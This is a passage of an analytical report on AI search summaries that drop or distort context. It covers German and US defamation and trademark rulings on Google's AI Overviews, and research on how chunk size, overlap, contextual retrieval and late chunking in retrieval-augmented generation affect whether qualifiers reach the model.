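The most detailed ruling so far on an AI summary and its sources comes from Germany. In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing group. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to subscription traps run by other companies, claimed that it changed its name to avoid detection, and included advice not to pay unjustified demands.

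On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court Munich I granted the publisher and a related company an interim injunction. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood fairly unremarkable but the theory of liability unusual. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, whereas an ordinary search engine in Germany usually has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation, because it just links to other people's pages.

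The judgment in LG München I (2026) depends largely on what the cited pages contained. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and didn't mention the publisher. In the terms used earlier, this was faulty synthesis, since the overview seems to have joined complaints about one company to the name of another.

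Google argued that the links let users check the overview, and that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview made claims that went beyond the linked pages, so it wasn't merely passing on their content. They also said that a speaker doesn't normally escape liability for a statement just because readers could disprove it with further research.

For the second point, the Munich judges relied on German decisions about "Titelseitenleser", people who read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete statement by itself, German courts can judge it without the article inside. The judges applied the same reasoning to the overview, which was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to look further. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

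*Charleston*, an English case that might seem to support the opposite result, concerned a headline that was corrected by text on the same page. In the Munich case, readers who clicked on the first link would have found a warning about another company but no statement that the publisher was innocent. They would have had to infer that from the absence of its name.

LG München I also held that Google could have compared the overview with the pages behind it. Xu and colleagues did much the same with a language model in their audit, so this is technically realistic. The judges considered limiting this duty to cases where somebody had complained, but didn't need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. By the time of the ruling, Google was showing different overviews, some of which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

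The judges also reasoned that the publisher couldn't have sued the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claim. They added that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, people harmed by a less obvious one might have nobody to sue. They gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person had formed it as a belief.

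Intent didn't affect the result, because German law doesn't require fault for an injunction of this kind and the meaning of a statement depends on how an unbiased, reasonable audience would understand it. The injunction covered eight of the ten claims the parent company had challenged, and Google had to pay 80% of the court costs. The ruling wasn't final when Connor reported on it for the German broadcaster DW, and Google said it would appeal.

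A Berlin court reached a different result four days later in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews that mentioned its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to shops selling them. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the Regional Court Berlin II found that the overviews reflected the ordinary search results and linked each statement to the matching result. Users would therefore see them as search information, not Google's own advertising, so Google hadn't used the trademarks itself.

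SKW Schwarz doesn't consider the rulings contradictory. The further an AI text goes beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the company's own statement. This principle is hard to apply to context stripping, because a sentence copied without its exception adds nothing to the source. A company might use the Berlin reasoning to argue that it had only passed on what the page contained.

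The Munich reasoning offers a possible answer to that argument. The judges considered the context of a statement only as far as the audience could recognise it, and a reader of an overview can't see an exception that appears only on the linked page. A business that looked dishonest because the overview left out an exception would therefore have a reasonable case. But neither court had to decide this, and trademark law concerns a different question from the law on reputation.

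### Two American cases

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar panel installer, is suing Google over AI Overviews that said the state's attorney general was suing the installer for deceptive sales practices. The complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (Wolf River Electric, 2025), goes through the cited sources one at a time. One overview cited four sources for its main claim: a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees, a customer review, an announcement by the attorney general, and a local news report headlined "Minnesota AG Suing Four Solar Panel Sales Companies".

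According to the complaint, none of the sources reports a lawsuit against Wolf River. The attorney general's announcement names ten parties and the news report lists the companies, but neither includes Wolf River. The complaint doesn't allege that the *Star Tribune* article also leaves out Wolf River, so the article may mention the company in some other connection. If it does, a system could have retrieved a passage about Wolf River and a passage about the lawsuit and wrongly joined them. That would resemble the Munich case, but it is a guess based on the wording of one side's complaint.

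Wolf River Electric also quotes a later overview, which called it a "solar lending company" that the attorney general had sued. The company points out that it doesn't lend money.

Wolf River's suit cites specific business losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer allegedly cancelled after reading about the supposed lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones of this type because of these losses and because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure. The company probably won't have to prove actual malice, the requirement that made Masson's case so difficult. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling didn't address whether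 the overviews were defamatory.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over false statements that he attributes to its AI, including statements by the chatbot Bard that he alleges came with invented sources. The case is less relevant to partial quotation, because an invented source has no context to omit. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) highlights that it may still help settle whether American companies are liable for what their AI systems produce. On 24 July 2026, the judge in the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) refused to dismiss the claim, so the case can continue, but the court hasn't yet decided whether Google defamed him.

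## How does chunk size affect the accuracy of answers?

The lawyer in *Precision* ended a quotation one sentence too early. A retrieval system can do the same by accident if a chunk ends there, and the probability of this is easy to calculate. Most of the many experiments on chunk size test whether a system can find a short fact, which is easier than keeping a fact together with its conditions.

### The odds of a bad cut

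Suppose a system cuts a document into chunks of S tokens and repeats the last O tokens of each chunk at the start of the next. A claim in the document has a qualifier, such as an exception or a date, d tokens away. If the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the cuts, the chance that no chunk holds both is:

- 0, if d is at most O
- (d − O) / (S − O), if d is between O and S
- 1, if d is S or more

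A new chunk starts every S − O tokens. Suppose the pair begins u tokens into the last chunk that starts before it. Then u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to S − O. The chunk doesn't hold both halves of the pair when u is greater than S − d, which is true for d − O of the S − O possible positions. Earlier chunks end sooner, so they can't hold both halves either.

If chunks are 400 tokens long and a qualifier is 100 tokens from its claim, the chance that no chunk contains both is 100/400, or 25%, without overlap. An overlap of 80 tokens lowers it to 20/320, or 6.25%. The next table gives the same calculation for the default settings described earlier.

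| Default setting | Qualifier 100 tokens away | 300 tokens away | 500 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (800 tokens, overlap 400) | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google Cloud (1,024 tokens, overlap 256) | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| AWS (300 tokens, overlap 60) | 17% | 100% | 100% |

Five hundred tokens is about 375 words, less than a page of most reports. If an exception comes two pages after its rule, all three settings will probably always put them in different chunks.

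The formula treats the claim and the qualifier as single points, but sentences have length, so the true odds of keeping the two together are slightly lower. The formula also assumes that cuts are random, whereas a splitter that prefers paragraph breaks will separate fewer pairs within a paragraph and more pairs that span two.

A split doesn't always produce a misleading answer, because the search may retrieve both chunks. The system can also fetch the chunks on either side of each match. If the chunks don't overlap, this recovers every qualifier up to S tokens away, so the 25% in the example falls to zero. However, it puts up to three times as much text in the prompt.

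### Why overlap can seem useless

In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) found no measurable benefit from overlap between chunks. They used short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, and had Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, write the answers. They tried chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, with either no overlap or 20% overlap. For each question, they added the best-matching chunks to the prompt until it reached a fixed budget, between 500 and 10,000 tokens. This let them compare small and large chunks using the same total amount of text.

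Overlap between chunks changed the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer by no more than 0.001. It changed BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning even if their wording differs, by no more than 0.004. A 20% overlap also means storing 1.25 times as many chunks, so Bennani and Moslonka recommend against overlap.

That is reasonable advice for short factual questions, and it is consistent with the formula. The answer is usually a name, a date or a number within one sentence. There may be no qualifier to lose, in which case d is effectively zero and splitting the text does little harm as long as the sentence stays whole.

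Even if a few questions depended on a qualifier, overlapping the chunks would barely change the average score. With 300-token chunks and a qualifier 100 tokens from the claim it modifies, a 20% overlap cuts the chance of splitting the two from 33% to 17%. If one question in a hundred depended on such a qualifier, and every split caused a wrong answer, overlap would raise the exact-match score by less than 0.002.

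Scoring can also hide the benefit of context. If the reference answer to a question about commuters is "one in three", an answer of "one in three" gets full marks whether or not the retrieved text showed that the survey covered one town in 1974.

A fixed budget also puts overlap at a disadvantage because repeated text takes up space that other chunks could have used. Bennani and Moslonka note that overlap mostly added near-duplicates. They advise checking their results on specialised material such as legal documents, where exceptions are common and overlap is more likely to help.

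### Answers lost before the search begins

Splitting documents into very small chunks can break up an answer before the system searches for it. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divided 20,958 Wikipedia paragraphs into chunks without overlap and checked whether the answers to 500 questions remained intact. At 80 tokens per chunk, 23 answers were lost, compared with 14 at 100 tokens, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140.

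Besides chunk size, another cause was that the software discarded any chunk of 20 tokens or fewer, presumably because chunks that short are rarely useful. Splitting a 170-token paragraph every 80 tokens leaves a final chunk of 10 tokens, which is discarded along with any answer in it, but splitting it every 140 tokens leaves a final chunk of 30, which is kept.

An overlap of 20 tokens would have made this filter almost harmless, because the previous chunk would already contain any final piece that short. So overlap can matter even for short factual answers if another part of the software discards text. Muthyam did not test overlap, leaving it out to isolate the effect of chunk size.

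The check covered only the answer itself, so a chunk that kept "$15" but lost the exception for small balances would have counted as preserved.

### Do larger chunks give better answers?

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) studied how a chatbot can remember long conversations, and one of its tests varied chunk size. In that test, An planted facts at known points in 50 artificial conversations and asked questions that required combining two or three of those facts, such as why somebody had made a decision. GPT-4o mini answered from the top five or ten chunks, and an answer passed if it contained at least 80% of the expected keywords.

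| Chunk size (overlap), in characters | Pass rate with 5 chunks | Pass rate with 10 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (50) | 43.5% | 50.5% |
| 512 (100) | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| 1,024 (200) | 63.0% | 63.0% |

Larger chunks also put more text in the prompt, so the fairest comparisons keep the total amount of text the same. Five chunks of 1,024 characters scored 63.0%, while ten of 512 scored 52.5%. This suggests that keeping neighbouring text together helped. But there was no gain at the next size down, where five chunks of 512 characters scored 49.0% and ten of 256 scored 50.5%.

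The largest of these chunks is about 256 tokens, less than the AWS default, so the results don't show whether 800-token chunks would give more accurate answers than 300-token chunks. The test had 176 questions, and an earlier run of the 512-character setting scored 55.5%. An calls the test a fragile basis for conclusions about retrieval system design.

Results on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations, provide some evidence that larger chunks help. Raising the chunk size from 512 to 768 characters raised accuracy from 43.1% to 47.2%, although in this test the larger chunks also gave the model more text. In a separate comparison with roughly equal amounts of text, single sentences scored 6.6 points lower than chunks. Removing the overlap between chunks lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 42.8%, but that is a difference of about eight questions out of 699 and could easily be chance.

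Smaller chunks work better for some kinds of text. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance*, split books into sentences, paragraphs, pages and chapters and searched each version with 100 prompts. Paragraphs worked best for a mathematics textbook, followed closely by sentences. Sentences worked best by far for a narrative text, but they scored only 0.294 on a scale where 1 means the first result always contained the answer and 0.5 means the second one did.

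The paper concludes that narrative documents tend to benefit from larger chunks, but its own result shows the opposite. It also says it will measure answer quality but reports only how high the right chunk ranked, even though a single sentence can rank first and still lack the context a reader needs to understand it.

How a system cuts documents into chunks may matter as much as the length of the chunks. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 chunking methods across six fields and five embedding models. Fixed-size chunking often did worse than methods that followed a document's structure or adapted to it.

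The gap can be small, though. In tests by Śmigielski and colleagues, a relevant chunk appeared among the top five results 87.7% of the time on average with plain 512-token chunks, and 89.4% with the best method that finished on every dataset. Where a dataset marked the exact words of the answer, any chunk that overlapped them counted as relevant, even if it lacked its heading or exceptions.

### When more text makes answers worse

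Bennani and Moslonka found that retrieving more chunks, to make up for the context that small ones may lose, helps only up to a point. With 300-token chunks that kept sentences whole, BERTScore was steady between 500 and 2,500 tokens of retrieved text and then fell, ending 4–5% lower at 10,000. They call this a "context cliff", although the drop is small and gradual. Exact matches peaked at about 2,500 tokens.

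The change in abstention was much larger. The researchers told the model to write "NONE" if the text was insufficient, and it did so for about 30% of questions at 500 tokens but only 11% at 10,000. Some of that drop is an improvement, because more text is more likely to contain the answer. But beyond 2,500 tokens the model declined fewer questions and also got fewer exactly right, so the share of answers that didn't match the reference must have risen.

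Muthyam saw a similar decline at much shorter lengths. Retrieving five chunks instead of two raised the chance of finding the right source paragraph from 73% to 83%. But the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, peaked at 0.540 with three chunks and fell to 0.426 with five.

That drop may have happened because the software cut off part of the question in some prompts. The model was FLAN-T5 base, which is small and old, and the software cut its prompts off at 512 tokens. With five chunks, the average prompt was already 470 tokens long, and the question came after the retrieved text.

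Developers shouldn't adopt 2,500 tokens as a general limit, because current models can handle far more text and Bennani and Moslonka warn that the length at which answers get worse depends on the model. In An's tests, GPT-4o did better with a whole conversation of about 26,000 tokens than with retrieved chunks, but it did better with chunks when the conversation reached about 115,000 tokens.

The average also obscures a trade-off. Any text beyond the sentence that answers a question about a single fact may be a distraction, but for a question about a rule, the twelfth chunk may contain the exception. A developer who retrieves less text to improve scores on short factual questions could be removing the exceptions from answers about rules.

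### Better searches didn't mean more faithful answers

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested how chunk size and other settings in a RAG system work together. They built LASAGNA, a framework for replacing one part of the system while keeping the others fixed, and ran 450 configurations on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents.

The choice of chunking method changed retrieval scores by up to 0.126 across 20 configurations, a relative difference of 36%. Most of the other settings had a smaller effect. The scores are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

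However, the researchers merged chunks from the same document before scoring, so a system that found the right report but the wrong page would get full credit. The 0.126 shows that chunking affects which documents a system finds, but it doesn't measure whether the system finds the part of a document that qualifies a claim.

Two other factors, query rewriting and checking steps, were most strongly associated with faithfulness to the passage, which GPT-5.1 judged using Ragas. Query rewriting rephrases the question or splits it up before searching. In checking steps, a model assesses the retrieved text or a draft answer. Each factor was associated with about 22% of the variation, though these shares can overlap. The embedding model, which mattered most for retrieval, was associated with less than 2%.

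Across matched configurations, retrieval and faithfulness scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). This makes sense, because a model can retrieve the wrong document and report it accurately, or retrieve the right one and misreport it.

The checks didn't always improve faithfulness. In a test of 20 combinations of system features, the highest faithfulness score was 0.911, for a system with quality checks and no query rewriting. The lowest was 0.539, for a system that searched with several versions of the question and used a different kind of check. But in another experiment, faithfulness was highest when the checks for hallucination and answer quality were switched off.

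Levy and colleagues found that the checks could trigger a refinement step that discarded supporting evidence. On one question that required combining several facts, this step removed 14 of the 15 retrieved chunks. Even if a developer chose the chunk size and overlap carefully, a later step could still remove the qualifier.

The main experiment tested each configuration on only 56 questions, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rescored a sample of answers, its scores agreed only moderately with GPT-5.1's. The best configuration also changed with the size of the collection. A simple configuration scored highest with 5,000 documents, but with 200,000 it scored 0.432, while a more elaborate one scored 0.491. The elaborate configuration cut documents into hierarchical chunks, among other changes. Many published comparisons use small collections, so the configurations that score best in them may not be the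 best for a large company's archive.

### What do models do when the text isn't enough?

If splitting a document into chunks removes something important, the model could still avoid an error by declining to answer or by searching again. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models do this. The paper defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille shows that the country is France.

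Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples. The researchers then used the model to sort questions from three datasets. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made the text sufficient for modestly more questions, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

When the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they were still right between 35% and 62% of the time. Many of these correct answers probably came from knowledge learned in training, but some questions had only two possible answers, and others needed just one missing link that the model could supply. Always declining when the text is insufficient is therefore hard to justify, because it would lose many correct answers.

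Retrieval made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make models overconfident. But these figures include questions that the retrieved text answered, so part of the drop is the intended effect of retrieval.

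In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) avoided this problem by counting abstentions only on questions that the system had no way to answer. They gave 27 models access to the *Minecraft* wiki as it stood in March 2025, then asked about items the wiki added later. One round of retrieval increased correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations, the opposite of the earlier result. Retrieving related pages that didn't mention an item apparently helped the models identify questions they couldn't answer.

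Retrieving more text partly undid the benefit. Models correctly abstained less often in 30 of the 40 configurations when they could request up to two more searches, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). They also correctly abstained less often when they received ten chunks instead of five. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better at abstaining when they should.

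When the retrieved text didn't mention something, some models took that as evidence that it didn't exist. The retrieved pages didn't cover copper horse armour, for example, and Qwen3 32B answered that the item didn't exist and therefore gave no protection. It actually gives 4 points. The same reasoning would be dangerous with the fictional drug trial, where a model could be given a passage that doesn't mention liver failure and answer that there was none.

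When An had a model check whether the evidence was sufficient before answering, correct refusals of unanswerable LoCoMo questions rose from 10.8% to 59.4%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 44.6% to 25.6%. Even without such a step, models were often either overconfident or overcautious on RefusalBench, a test summarised in *MARO* (2026), and *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found models declining questions that the text did answer.

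Changing the search may be a better option. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from three datasets and compared two systems that could search repeatedly. The system that searched for exact words with logical conditions declined to answer 82.8% of the time, while the one that combined keywords with vector similarity declined 76.7% of the time. When an exact search keeps finding nothing, the model has a clearer sign that the evidence is missing.

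None of this helps much with a passage that looks complete. "No serious side effects were seen" supports a plausible answer to a question about side effects, so it is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. The liver failures would make the text contradictory only if the system had retrieved them too. A version of their check that takes less compute is even weaker. It splits the text into blocks of 1,600 tokens and accepts all of it if any one block is sufficient, so an exception in another block wouldn't change the result.

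### Keeping the qualifier isn't always enough

A model can drop a qualifier even when the chunk contains it. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked models three-part questions and gave them reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction to stick to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something cut these rates to zero and 6%.

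The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, a test score of 6.5 that most programmes require became the required score, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers to the covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added or exaggerated claim. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, the figures for the same answers were 17% and 19%.

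One person wrote all 30 cases in this small pilot and also did the hand-checking. The judges disagreed with that person on about a third of the parts in the final round, mostly over whether an answer was slightly overstated. Still, larger chunks can't prevent this kind of error, because the word missing from the answer was already in the retrieved text.

### What the experiments measure

None of these studies measures whether answers are faithful to the source. The table shows what each one measures and when a missing qualifier would lower the score.

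| Study | Main outcomes | When a lost qualifier would lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bennani and Moslonka | Match with a short reference answer, abstention | If the reference answer depends on it |
| Muthyam | Survival of the answer's words, match with a reference answer | If the reference answer depends on it |
| An | Expected keywords, or a judge's comparison with a reference answer | If the keywords or reference answer include it |
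| Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Rank of the first chunk that contains the answer | If the judge considers the chunk inadequate without it |
| Śmigielski and colleagues | Retrieval of relevant chunks, a judge's comparison with a reference answer | If the reference answer includes it |
| Levy and colleagues | Rank of the right document, faithfulness to the passage | Rarely, since the judge doesn't see the missing text |
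| Joren and colleagues | Correct, wrong or declined | If the reference answer depends on it |
| Thakur and colleagues | Correct abstention, accuracy | If the reference answer depends on it |
| Mohammadi | Claims that go beyond the supplied material | If the material contains it and the answer drops it |

Other chunking studies measure similar outcomes. Kreileder and colleagues combine Ragas faithfulness and answer relevancy into an "Answer Quality Score", which has the same limitation as passage-level faithfulness. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), which chooses a chunking method for each document, measures retrieval quality and answer correctness.

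Scoring against reference answers comes closest to what is needed, provided that the questions are about rules with exceptions. An exact-match score would catch the credit card error described earlier, a $15 minimum payment on a $10 balance. Repeating Bennani and Moslonka's experiment with a few hundred such questions, and recording how far each exception is from its rule in the text, would show whether overlap helps as much as the formula predicts.

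## Do search indexes that record context prevent misstatement?

Larger chunks and overlap keep a qualifier with its claim only if the two are close together. Two newer methods instead change what the search index records about each chunk. Contextual retrieval adds a written note to the chunk's index entry, and late chunking uses the surrounding text when computing the chunk's vector. Both can help a system find passages it would otherwise miss, but the model may still receive those passages without their context.

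### One sentence indexed in two ways

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, published in September 2024, gives this example from a company filing: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The sentence doesn't name the company or the quarter, so a search for ACME Corp's growth in the second quarter of 2023 could easily miss it.

Contextual retrieval handles the sentence as follows:

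1. The system cuts the filing into chunks as usual.
2. It gives a language model the whole filing and one chunk, and asks for a short note that places the chunk in the document.
3. The model writes the note, usually in 50 to 100 tokens. In Anthropic's example, the note identifies an SEC filing on ACME's performance in the second quarter of 2023 and adds that revenue in the previous quarter was $314 million.
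4. The system puts the note in front of the chunk and embeds the two together. It also adds both to a keyword index that ranks matches with BM25, a standard formula.

The system repeats this for every chunk, and a search for "ACME" can now match the sentence. Anthropic put the one-off cost at $1.02 per million tokens of documents.

Late chunking needs no notes:

1. The embedding model reads the whole filing, or as much of it as fits (8,192 tokens for several common models), and produces a vector for every token. Each vector depends on the text around the token, so the one for "company" can reflect an earlier mention of ACME.
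2. The system then marks where each chunk begins and ends.
3. It averages the token vectors inside each chunk:

chunk vector = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of the chunk's n tokens. Ordinary chunking often uses the same average, but the embedding model processes only the chunk, so "company" could refer to any company.

### Does the model see the added context?

With late chunking, the added context exists only in the vector, which the answering model never receives. The search may find the right sentence because its vector reflects ACME, but the prompt still contains only "The company's revenue grew by 3%". MongoDB makes the same point about a related method, which adds information from the rest of the document to the embeddings but leaves the chunk's text unchanged. If the prompt includes chunks from several filings, each chunk can be matched to its company only through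 some other clue, such as a file name.

A note in contextual retrieval is ordinary text, so the developer can choose whether to send it to the model. Anthropic only suggests that answers "may be improved" by including the note, clearly separated from the chunk. Two products could therefore both use contextual retrieval while only one shows its model the notes. Sending the notes may also introduce mistakes that aren't in the source, because a language model wrote them.

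The note's content also depends on the instructions for writing it. In its prompt, Anthropic asks for context "for the purposes of improving search retrieval of the chunk", but doesn't ask for exceptions or later corrections. In the fictional drug trial, a note on "No serious side effects were seen" might mention the first month and perhaps the age limit, but could easily leave out the liver failures.

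A note on the chunk about liver failure might help more, because it would probably use the words "side effects", which the chunk lacks. A question about side effects would then be more likely to retrieve that chunk along with the reassuring one. This is the best reason to expect a better index to prevent some misstatements, even if the model never sees the notes.

### Where the 67% comes from

Anthropic tested contextual retrieval on code, fiction and scientific papers and measured how much of the relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks.

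| Search method | Missing from the top 20 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7% | – |
| Embeddings of chunks with notes | 3.7% | 35% |
| The same, plus keyword search on chunks with notes | 2.9% | 49% |
| The same, plus reranking | 1.9% | 67% |

Only the first reduction is due to the notes alone. Anthropic also found that keyword search and reranking are worth adding in general, so they would presumably have produced some of the 67% reduction on ordinary chunks, without the notes. The absolute gains are also modest. For every 1,000 relevant items, the notes alone recovered 20 that the search had missed.

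Anthropic sells the models that write such notes, and *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* points out that Anthropic's benchmark is proprietary. The company did release 248 questions about nine codebases with its developer guide, *Enhancing RAG with contextual retrieval* (2024). Adding notes raised the share of expected chunks found in the top ten results for these questions from about 87% to 95%. The guide's scoring code compares only each chunk's original text with the expected text, so it doesn't test whether the notes are accurate.

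### A benchmark built to need context

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* introduced ConTEB, a public benchmark for searches that depend on context. Five of its eight datasets adapt existing collections of questions and documents. The researchers built the other three so that a chunk would often be inadequate without its context. For two of them, on football and geography, they used a language model to remove explicit mentions of the document's subject from every chunk except the first. The third is the set of ambiguous questions, described earlier, about an insurance document.

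The table averages the published scores for each group. They are nDCG@10 scores, the ranking measure described earlier, here out of 100.

| Method | Five adapted datasets | Three built to need context | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 65.6 | 29.2 | 52.0 |
| Late chunking | 60.6 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| Contextual retrieval | 67.1 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Late chunking with extra training | 70.0 | 84.9 | 75.6 |

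Contextual retrieval gained 20 points overall, but only 1.5 on the five adapted datasets. Notes can therefore help a great deal when a chunk lacks its subject, but these results don't measure how often that happens in a real collection.

Late chunking worsened results on the adapted datasets, mainly because its score on COVID-QA, a set of medical questions, fell from 61.7 to 40.0. Those questions tend to share technical terms with the chunk that answers them, so the researchers think the surrounding text only added noise.

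The extra training, called InSeNT, teaches the embedding model to use the rest of the document while keeping each chunk distinct from its neighbours. It recovered most of the loss on COVID-QA. Its average score on the adapted datasets is slightly inflated, though, because the training data included material from three of them.

### Finding the document but losing the passage

Zhou and colleagues tested late chunking on two tasks, using six ways of cutting text and four embedding models. In the first task, the system had to find the right document in a collection. Late chunking raised scores by 3% to 6% on average, depending on the model. The method that breaks text into single facts had done badly without context, and it gained the most.

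In the second task, the system had to find a passage within one of 100 literary books. Late chunking lowered the score in 21 of the 24 combinations, although the paper's text describes the loss as universal. The average loss ranged from 4% for one embedding model to 53% for another.

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a document's chunks look more alike when their vectors reflect the themes of the whole document, which fits the purpose of InSeNT's training. If they are right, this would make context stripping harder to prevent, because an exception is usually in the same document as its rule. A system could get better at finding the right contract but worse at finding the clause that limits a refund.

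Novels are an unusual test because most are far too long for an embedding model to process at once and their passages share characters and settings. A 20-page contract would not necessarily show a 53% loss.

### A placebo for headings

Any words added to a chunk change its vector, so an improvement in retrieval might come from the extra text itself rather than its meaning. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested this with a placebo. They used 200 Wikipedia articles with 951 generated questions, and 1,585 research papers with 4,303 questions from human readers.

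A language model first divided each document into sections and gave them headings. In one version of the index, each chunk began with its own heading path, such as "Drug trial > Results > First month". In the placebo version, each chunk began with a path from another document, such as "Medieval castles > Defences > Towers". (Both examples are invented.) The researchers matched the placebo paths to the real ones in format and number of levels, and kept their lengths similar overall.

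| What the system indexed | Wikipedia | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size chunks | about 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed-size chunks with written notes | about 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Chunks cut at section boundaries | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Section chunks with placebo headings | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Section chunks with their own headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |

These scores are a version of nDCG that credits only evidence that higher-ranked chunks haven't already covered. The chunks' own headings beat the placebo on both collections, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the meaning of the headings matters. On the research papers, wrong headings produced lower scores than no headings.

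The effects are small, however, and where the text was split mattered more than whether headings were added. Splitting at section boundaries improved scores over fixed-size chunks by about 0.041 and 0.019, two to four times as much as adding headings did. It also scored higher than fixed-size chunks with written notes, at least on average. Kuehlkamp and colleagues recommend splitting at the author's section boundaries and adding one level of heading.

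They had no placebo for the written notes, so it's unclear how much of the notes' benefit comes from their content. They also didn't try adding notes to chunks cut at section boundaries, which might have worked even better.

The notes also take up space. When the researchers limited the retrieved text to 512 tokens, including any notes, fixed-size chunks with notes covered less of the evidence than those without (0.167 against 0.187 on Wikipedia). At 2,048 tokens, the two were almost equal. The notes take up this space only if the system sends them to the model, but the model can't read them otherwise.

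### Laws that refer to other sections

Legal text is a hard case because a provision may depend on another section thousands of words away. In *CRAwLeR*, a thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested this with Danish and Polish laws. In one Danish example, section 201 requires the state to pay for an advisory service "according to section 163". Section 163 explains that the service gives free advice to families of children with reduced physical or mental functioning. If a parent asks whether the state pays for that advice, section 201 has the answer but doesn't mention children.

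The researchers had a language model write questions of this kind, then removed every question for which an ordinary keyword or vector search ranked the right chunk in the top ten. This left 158 Danish and 300 Polish questions. They checked 28 from each set by hand and found that 24 of the Danish questions and 22 of the Polish were sound.

With contextual retrieval, vector search put the right chunk in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, but ranked it first for fewer than one in five. Ordinary search would score close to zero on these questions because of how the researchers selected them, so the gain is weak evidence of how much contextual retrieval would help in everyday legal searches.

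Jalocha and Michelsen then read the notes for sampled questions that both keyword and vector search had missed. In the Polish sample, the notes mostly repeated the chunk or added nothing useful. In the Danish sample, three of the eight notes described the wrong topic and the other five were too vague.

One Danish provision sets out how a municipal board gives vacant homes to elderly people, with an exception in another section. The software wrote a note to restore the chunk's context. The note accurately described the waiting list and the order of allocation but left out the exception, which the question was about.

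A better model might have written a better note. When the researchers used a smaller model from the same family to write the Polish notes, the share of right chunks in the top ten fell from 59% to 42%. Switching to an embedding model they expected to be weaker made almost no difference. The larger note-writing model, Qwen3-235B, is from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

In 16 of 24 Danish and 17 of 22 Polish cases in the sample, the search also ranked the section that a provision refers to above the provision itself. Jalocha and Michelsen treat this as confusion by the search system, but it may help a model answer questions. For example, section 201 doesn't explain what the advisory service is, so a model also needs section 163.

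Late chunking would have difficulty with these laws because of their length. The researchers chose documents of at least 32,000 tokens, about four times what several common embedding models can read at once. Systems can process a long document in several stretches, but a provision's vector then reflects only the stretch that contains it, and the provision may refer to a section in a different stretch.

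### Choosing between near-identical documents

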